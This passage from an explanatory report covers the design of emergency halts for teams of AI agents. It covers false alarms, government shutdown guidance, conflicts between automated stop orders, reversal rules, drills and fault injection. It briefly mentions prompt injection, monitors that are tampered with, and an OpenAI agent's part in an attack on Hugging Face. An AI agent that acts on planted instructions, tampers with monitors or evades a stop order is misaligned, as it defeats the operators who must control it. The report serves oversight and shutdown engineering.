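Gruetzemacher's rule for release supports this. Relaxing containment before removing the threat recreates the original situation, which is roughly what happened when OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July. After a halt, systems should first run in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. The framework rests on analogies with markets, power grids and nuclear strategy rather than on experiments, so it is more useful for identifying which questions to settle than for showing which answers work.

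### False alarms, deliberate triggers and other objections

Automatic responses will often be wrong, because real incidents are rare. Suppose the firm's agents complete 1,000 tasks a day, one real incident occurs each month, and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of tasks. The firm then gets about 300 false alarms for each real incident. If every alarm terminated an agent, the firm would lose 300 healthy jobs a month. If each one instead held a single action for five minutes, the delays would total 25 hours a month, which may be tolerable. This is the main reason to require little evidence for a hold and much more for a termination.

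Nobody has good figures for the real false-alarm rate, and OpenAI has published none for Control Room. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but with so few tasks the true rate could still be about 3.5%, or 35 false alarms a day at the firm. The browser agent also failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for other reasons, and the researchers report no false-alarm test for the agent that wrote code. Even without false alarms, safe tasks took 40% to 44% longer with AIR.

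An attacker could use the rules to halt the firm. If a suspicious sentence in a supplier's e-mail is enough to hold all payments, anyone who can write to the firm can stop it from paying its bills. The firm can make this harder, but not impossible, by tying triggers to what agents do, such as requesting a payment at ten times the usual price, and by keeping an automatic hold as narrow as the evidence allows. Attackers gain less from triggering a hold, which delays payments, than from triggering a termination, which would destroy work and might leave payments unrecorded. Repeated alarms from one source should go to a person and should not switch the trigger off, since that may be what the attacker wants.

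Halting an agent that provides a service people depend on can do more harm than the error itself. If an agent orders medicines for a hospital, for example, holding a wrong order protects patients, but holding every order could leave them without treatment. The response authorised in advance for such a service has to include a substitute, such as staff who place urgent orders by telephone. Gruetzemacher argues that such preparations also make a halt more likely when it is needed, because decision-makers are more willing to authorise a shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. If no substitute exists, the organisation should probably not let the agent run the service alone.

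People may also come to approve releases by habit. A manager who has seen 300 false alarms will be tempted to release the next payment without reading it, and a 30-minute deadline adds pressure to declare an alert false. In OpenAI's system for long sessions, the user releases the pause and presumably wants the work to continue. The firm could ask someone other than the task's owner to approve a release and record the reason. It could also test reviewers by occasionally planting a bad payment among the held ones. Most importantly, it needs to reduce the number of false alarms, because no procedure will keep a person attentive through hundreds of them.

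### What official guidance and laws require

Official texts differ on whether they expect someone to stop an agent, a system or a model. In the price list example, an operator has to stop the agents that have read a bad output, a group that doesn't correspond to any single agent, system or model. The US agencies' guide of October 2026 comes closest to dealing with such groups.

NIST, NSA and CISA, which call the most advanced AI "super intelligence" (SI), have issued a guide with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The agencies recommend a written policy that sets out intended responses to defined scenarios, infrastructure that enforces it automatically, severity scores and drills. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*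 adds that the guide calls for shutdown policies that cover control failures and monitors that have failed or been tampered with. Before a restart, operators should check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work.

The agencies do address multiple agents. Their definition of a "control incident" covers "one or more" agents, and they mention systems with several sub-agents. They advise operators to limit communication between agents to intended channels and, where possible, to use infrastructure only once. In July, OpenAI's shared package repository was the opposite of this.

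However, the definition excludes some cases in which an operator would need a halt. An incident counts only if the agent's actions were uninstructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions caused by prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted in what the agent reads, count as instructed. The wrong price list would probably not count as an incident either, since the Writer broke no rule. A firm's own policy should therefore respond to what agents do, whatever the cause.

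Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the NIST guide leaves victims exposed. One of the guide's ten practices covers coordinating with affected parties, but all ten are voluntary, so a victim such as Hugging Face can't rely on that practice being followed.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will eventually replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" rapidly if an agent behaves unexpectedly, CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. Organisations should also define red lines and tell the agent when to stop and ask for human approval, according to DIGIT.

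In earlier guidance, the NCSC advised teams to establish before deployment who approves an agent's access, who monitors it and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC also notes, in a text republished by New Business, that agents can create sub-agents. Stopping one agent doesn't necessarily stop its sub-agents, so an organisation has to plan for those as well.

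Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. An agent that pays suppliers would probably not count. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. They must also be made aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, a problem close to approval by habit. The article is written for a single system and sets no rules for other systems that have already used its output.

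An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. However, since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, as The Next Web (2026) reports. This power may help against a model that is dangerous in general, but it is not designed to stop a group of agents within minutes.

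In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow the Department of Homeland Security to intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes dangerous actions that its developer did not expect, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案* (iFeng, 2026). The bill would also require AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House in July, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

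The bill was still pending in the House in early September, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*. A separate House proposal would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has called for the National Security Agency to test such models before public release. Audits and tests might reveal in advance that a company can't stop its agents, but they wouldn't settle who may order a halt.

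## What goes wrong when several responses run at once, and how can they be tested?

So far, one operator has given every order at the wholesale firm. A real halt often involves several responders (people and programs that can order a stop, a release or a repair). At the firm, a monitor can pause agents, a security officer can revoke credentials, and an ordinary program called a supervisor restarts any agent that crashes. They can all follow their own rules correctly and still undo one another's work.

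### Five collisions

Suppose a second incident begins while the operator is dealing with the wrong price list (incident A). At 10:12 a monitor finds that the firm's supplier records contain forged bank details for one supplier, taken from a fraudulent e-mail (incident B). The Payer has read those records.

The operator pauses the Payer at 10:06 because of A, and the monitor pauses it again at 10:12 because of B. When the corrected price list passes its check at 10:20, the operator resumes the Payer. If the software stores only "paused" or "running", the resume command ends both pauses, and the Payer may send money to a criminal even though its prices are now correct.

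Revoking a credential can leave a payment half finished. Suppose the bank has reserved the money for the 13th payment but not yet transferred it, and the operator wants to cancel the reservation. At 10:13 the security officer revokes the Payer's bank credential in case the forger has it. The cancellation needs the same credential, so the bank refuses it and the money stays reserved.

Two responders can also reverse the same payment. Suppose the Payer has paid 1,000 euros on an invoice for 100. The operator asks the bank to recall the extra 900 euros, and so does a program that regularly compares payments with invoices. If the bank carries out both requests, it takes back 1,800 euros, and the supplier has 800 euros less than before the firm paid.

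At 10:14 the security officer terminates the Payer. The supervisor must keep five agents running, so when it finds only four, it starts a new Payer from a saved copy. Epoch numbers make the old permissions useless, but if the supervisor gives every new agent fresh permissions, the new Payer can still make payments.

The termination also erases the Payer's working memory, which the firm may need to find out whether the Payer used the forged details or passed them to the helper. A hold would have stopped the payments and kept the memory.

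### Similar collisions in other industries

We deduced these five cases from how such software works. We found no study of conflicting automated responses in multi-agent AI systems, but a conflict between automated responses in cloud computing is well documented.

In October 2025 two copies of a maintenance program at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, disabled DynamoDB, a database service on which many others depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that a planning program regularly writes a new plan containing the service's network addresses. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect. Two of the copies collided as follows:

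1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile the planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor relied on its old check and overwrote the newer plan with its outdated one.
4. The other Enactor ran its routine clean-up, which deleted very old plans, including the one now in force.

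The service lost all its addresses, and no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers took 50 minutes to identify the problem and restored the addresses by hand after more than two and a half hours. AWS then switched off the planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

Later in the same outage, new servers entered service before their network settings arrived, so their health checks alternated between failing and passing. An automatic safeguard made matters worse by responding with the removal of working capacity, and engineers had to switch it off to restore that capacity. AWS plans to limit how much capacity the safeguard can remove. The wholesale firm could similarly limit how many agents a monitor may terminate without a person's approval.

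Engineers of mobile networks have studied such conflicts for longer. *On the Necessity and Design of Coordination Mechanism for Cognitive Autonomous Networks* (2020) distinguishes three types of conflict between automated functions, and the firm's collisions include an example of each:

- In a configuration conflict, two functions set the same value, as the operator and the monitor do with the Payer's "paused" setting.
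- In a measurement conflict, one function changes what another measures. The termination makes the supervisor see a missing agent.
- In a characteristic conflict, one function's result depends on another's. The revocation decides whether the reversal can work.

Telecoms researchers haven't settled how to resolve these conflicts either. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) lists as open questions what to do when two controllers are equally critical and how to judge, at the moment of decision, whether an action is reversible.

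### The highest class wins

Conflicts between stop orders are fairly easy to avoid. Suppose the firm numbers its three response classes: 1 holds external actions, 2 pauses an agent, and 3 terminates it and revokes its credentials. An agent that nobody has stopped is at 0. The order in which stop orders arrive doesn't matter if the firm follows two rules:

- each class includes all the effects of the classes below it;
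- the system applies the highest class that anyone has ordered.

To follow the first rule, class 2 must also hold payments from any program the paused agent has already started. If class 1 saves a copy of the agent's memory and logs, class 3 must save one before it terminates the agent, which prevents the loss of evidence in the example. The firm should limit the copying to a few seconds, because an agent that has found a way around the gateway can do damage during that time.

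Suppose a monitor orders a hold on the Payer and the operator orders a pause at almost the same moment. The two orders reach two of the firm's sites in opposite sequence, and then the hold arrives a second time:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any order | 0 | 0 |
| First order | Hold: max(0, 1) = 1 | Pause: max(0, 2) = 2 |
| Second order | Pause: max(1, 2) = 2 | Hold: max(2, 1) = 2 |
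| Repeated hold | max(2, 1) = 2 | max(2, 1) = 2 |

Both sites end with a pause. If each site had followed only the latest order, the repeated hold would have replaced the pause at both, and the Payer would have resumed work while the gateway was closed.

The rule works because taking a maximum has three properties:

- max(a, b) = max(b, a), so the sequence doesn't matter;
- max(max(a, b), c) = max(a, max(b, c)), so the grouping doesn't matter;
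- max(a, a) = a, so repetition doesn't matter.

*Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) gives a general proof that copies of a record on several computers always agree once they have received the same updates, provided three conditions hold. Any two values of the record must have a least upper bound, the smallest value that is at least as high as both. Merging two copies must produce that bound, and no update may lower the value. The copies don't have to coordinate, and the result holds even if all but one of the computers crash.

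Each site can therefore act on a stop order immediately, and the operator can safely send the same order several times by different routes. But the proof sets no limit on how long an order takes to arrive, and a site that has received nothing stays at 0, so the firm still needs leases. Shapiro and colleagues also assume that computers can crash but don't send false information, so agents must not be able to write to the record.

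### Why releases break the rule

The highest-class rule provides no way to release an agent. If the operator sends a 0 for the Payer at 10:20, the maximum of 2 and 0 is still 2, so the Payer stays paused.

If a release resets the value to 0, it violates the condition that no update may lower the value, and the order in which messages arrive matters again. A pause followed by a release leaves the Payer running, but if the release arrives before the pause, the Payer stays stopped. A repeated release can also arrive after the monitor's pause for incident B and cancel it.

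Timestamps don't solve this either. If the newest order takes precedence, a release of A stamped 10:20:00 cancels a pause for B stamped 10:19:59, even though the operator who released A may not have known about B. Shapiro and colleagues note that letting the last writer win puts all updates in a single order but loses concurrent ones.

The firm can solve the problem by recording each incident's hold separately and freeing an agent only when no hold remains. It keeps two lists for each agent, one of stop orders and one of releases, and never deletes an entry from either. A stop order is open if it has no matching release. The agent's class is the highest class among its open orders, or 0 if there are none.

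| Time | Event | Stop orders | Releases | Open | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:06 | The operator pauses the Payer for A | A | None | A | Paused |
| 10:12 | The monitor pauses the Payer for B | A, B | None | A, B | Paused |
| 10:20 | The operator releases A | A, B | A | B | Paused |
| 10:35 | The security officer restores the right bank details and releases B | A, B | A, B | None | Free |

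At 10:20 the Payer stays paused because B is still open. If the monitor had ordered only a hold for B, the Payer would have dropped to class 1 at 10:20, where it could calculate but not pay.

A site that receives the messages in a different order reaches the same result. Suppose it gets the release of A first, then the pause for B, and the pause for A last. The pause for A has no effect because the release of A is already on the list.

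Both lists only grow, so they meet the conditions of the proof even though the Payer's class can fall. Shapiro and colleagues describe this construction and credit it to Wuu and Bernstein. The survey *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2023) explains that a table of such records has the same properties, so one table can cover all the firm's agents.

### What separate holds require

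Each stop order needs a unique number. If the operator pauses the Payer for incident A again at 10:40 and the software reuses the label "A", the release from 10:20 will cancel the new pause. For the same reason, a release should list the exact orders it ends. If a second monitor orders another pause for A just as the operator releases the incident, that pause isn't on the list and stays in force. Shapiro and colleagues show that when one computer adds an entry while another removes it, designers can let either the addition or the removal take precedence, as long as the choice is always the same. In a halt, the addition should take precedence so that the stop order stays in force.

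The holds should apply to the Payer's role, not to a particular process. The supervisor can then check the lists before it starts a new Payer, and any replacement inherits the open orders. Releasing a termination only allows the supervisor to start a new agent and doesn't bring back the old one.

Sites should apply stop orders immediately but wait before applying releases. A site that has received the pause and the release for A, but not yet the pause for B, would wrongly free the Payer. The site should therefore request the other sites' lists before freeing an agent, and the gateway should check the lists again just before each external action. The delayed Enactor at AWS checked only once, at the start. Airlock, built by Zhan and colleagues, is similarly cautious and releases holds only when it classes a fault as "contained", not when it classes it as "not contained" or "indeterminate".

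The firm can keep both lists permanently because emergency orders are rare. Wuu and Bernstein's method lets a system discard an entry once every copy has received it, but the clean-up at AWS is a good reason not to delete anything.

Separate holds can still block each other. Suppose the operator can't release A until the Checker has approved a corrected list, but the monitor has also paused the Checker because of B. Neither has made a mistake, and the software has no way to rank the two incidents. The firm needs a person with authority over both, who could, for example, start a fresh Checker that has never read the forged details.

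### Rules for reversing actions

The highest-class rule can't cover reversals because, unlike stopping twice, reversing a payment twice does harm. The firm therefore needs three more rules.

**Responders should reverse actions only after tainted work has stopped.** If the operator recalls an overpayment while the orchestrator is still running, the orchestrator may see an unpaid invoice and tell the Payer to pay it again at the wrong price. Responders should wait until the holds are in force and they have read the logs up to that moment, as in Airlock's fence-then-prune procedure.

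**Each action should be reversed only once.** Every reversal should pass through one gateway, with a key derived from the original payment, such as "reverse payment 4". When the comparison program makes the second request, the gateway refuses it. The key must not include the amount, because a request to recall 900 euros and another to recall the full 1,000 would then count as different reversals.

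As with SoundGate's releases, a crash at the wrong moment could prevent the reversal from happening, so the gateway should record each reversal as requested, confirmed, failed or unknown. If the state is unknown, someone has to ask the bank what happened before trying again. Khan excludes reversing multi-stage payments from SoundGate's guarantees, so the firm would have to build this part itself.

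**A separate credential for reversals** should allow someone to cancel reservations and recall payments but not to make new ones, and no agent should have it. The security officer can then revoke the Payer's credential immediately, and someone can still release the money reserved for the 13th payment. Otherwise, the firm would have to choose between leaving a possibly stolen credential active and leaving that money reserved. A thief could use the reversal credential to take back legitimate payments, so a person should approve each use.

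A letter can't be reversed, only corrected, and the correction is a new external action that should go through the gateway like any other. The firm can list these options in advance for each kind of action, which partly avoids the telecoms researchers' problem of judging reversibility during an emergency.

### Stand-down drills

In a stand-down drill, an organisation orders agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that agents must be drilled while working as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together. It also argues that agents should have no access to systems until they have passed. The piece offers no drill results, but the July attack supports its point about teams.

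The firm could run a drill on a copy of its system, connected to a test bank and test mailboxes:

1. Plant a wrong price and forged bank details, and let the agents work until a payment is under way.
2. Have two responders order stops for A and B, and send some of the orders twice.
3. Try every credential that the stopped agents had. The services should refuse them all, except those that the response deliberately left active.
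4. Wait longer than the longest timer, scheduled payment or restart delay.
5. Release only A, and check that the Payer stays stopped.
6. Order the same reversal from two places, and check that the test bank carries it out once.
7. Release B, and check that each remaining invoice is paid once at the right price.

Testers should judge the result by the test bank's records. Zhan and colleagues scored their runs from records kept at the actions' destinations, not from Airlock's own logs. They also wrote down their predictions and pass marks before each set of tests, which makes it harder to explain away a failure.

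A drill should also test recovery on a large scale. When DynamoDB came back, the AWS system that manages physical servers had to renew its leases on all of them. This took so long that leases expired before the system had finished, which created more renewals. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited new work and restarted machines selectively, and needed about three hours to restore the leases. AWS is now building tests for that recovery process. A firm with 700 agents on leases could face the same problem if it released them all at once.

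### Losing and delaying messages on purpose

Drills on a healthy network are too easy, because in an emergency the network may be overloaded or partly broken. Testers should deliberately drop, delay and shorten messages during drills.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, introduced faults into ordinary messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Their software intercepted each targeted message after the sender had produced it and before the receiver used it. It then checked whether the planned fault had taken effect, since some runs ended too early. Runs without a fault passed through the same software, so interception couldn't explain the difference between runs with and without faults.

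Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. That share was 76.2% when only part of a message had arrived.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test stop orders, but a shortened stop order could fail in the same way. If "pause the Payer, the Mailer and the helper" arrives as "pause the Payer", the order is still valid, so the site wouldn't be expected to report an error. Each order should therefore include the number of agents it covers or a hash of its contents. The drill must also check what each agent did, because the absence of error messages is weak evidence that the full order was carried out.

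A flat arrangement of agents completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3% for a chain and 3.2% for a hierarchy. Most of the advantage arose when the receiving agent could get the same information by another route. This somewhat supports sending a stop order by two routes that don't share a weak point.

Delays can grow as they pass through a system. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a test on ChatDev, in which several agents write software together. Delaying one message between agents by one second lengthened the run by an average of 59 seconds. The median increase was 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average, and ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the increase. In a small demonstration system, the same delay added about 1.3 seconds.

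Testers can also slow the control commands. Besides the four-second delay already described, Zhan and colleagues tested a one-second delay, which raised Airlock's median time to confirm containment from 0.12 to 1.15 seconds. In all 72 runs in this series, no harmful action got through after containment was confirmed. The firm should also cut off one site for the whole drill. This tests whether the site's leases expire and stop its agents even if confirmation never arrives.

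### Checking every sequence of events

A drill tests only the sequences of events that happen to occur. For a small enough model, a program can test all of them.

Take one site, one agent and four messages: a pause and a release for A, and a pause and a release for B. They can arrive in 24 different sequences. The program checks that the Payer is free at the end, and that it never runs while the site has received a pause but not its release. The results for a single "paused or running" value and for separate holds are as follows:

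| Record | Payer stays stopped at the end | Payer runs despite an open pause |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | 12 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Separate holds | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The single value fails even when every pause arrives before its own release. Only six sequences remain in that case, and the Payer runs too early in four of them. In the two safe sequences, one incident ends before the other begins.

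If each message arrives twice, there are 2,520 sequences, which a computer can still check almost instantly. The number grows quickly with more agents, sites and crashes, so the model has to stay small, as it did in Khan's check of SoundGate.

Such a check can find design errors that a drill would probably miss, but it covers only what the designer put in the model. For example, if the model leaves out the supervisor, the check can't show that the supervisor restarts the Payer. The firm therefore needs both methods, and it should add any unexpected behavior it sees in a drill to the model.

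### Four measures of a halt

The firm can judge a drill by four measures. In the hypothetical results below, the operator orders the Payer, the Mailer, the Checker and the helper to stop at 10:06:00. The 13th payment goes through two seconds later, and the bank carries out a forgotten scheduled payment at 18:00.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the last external action | Time from the stop order to the last action by an agent it covers, according to the destination's records | 7 hours 54 minutes |
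| Actions after the order | Number of such actions, with their total value | 2 |
| Healthy work lost | Share of work unaffected by the error that didn't finish or that an agent had to repeat | 43 of 223 minutes, or 19% |
| Restarted agents | Number of stopped agents, or replacements for them, that run without a release | 1 |

The lost work is the 43 minutes of unrelated work by the Payer, the Mailer and the helper from the earlier example. The Reporter's three hours make up the rest of the 223 minutes.

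If the testers had stopped watching at 10:30, they would have reported two seconds and one action. The observation period therefore has to cover every scheduled action. Authorised reversals don't count as actions after the order, but accidentally reversing the same action a second time does.

No single measure is enough to judge the results. Stopping all five agents might prevent every later action and restart, but it would lose all 223 minutes of healthy work. The time to the last action can also be misleading, since one late payment may matter less than hundreds made in the first 30 seconds.

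How quickly a site confirms a command is a poor substitute for these measures. In Airlock's overload test, sites typically confirmed commands within about 40 milliseconds, but harmful actions got through in almost every run.

The firm also needs many drills. If 20 drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 successful drills in a row, which is practical only if the firm automates most of them.
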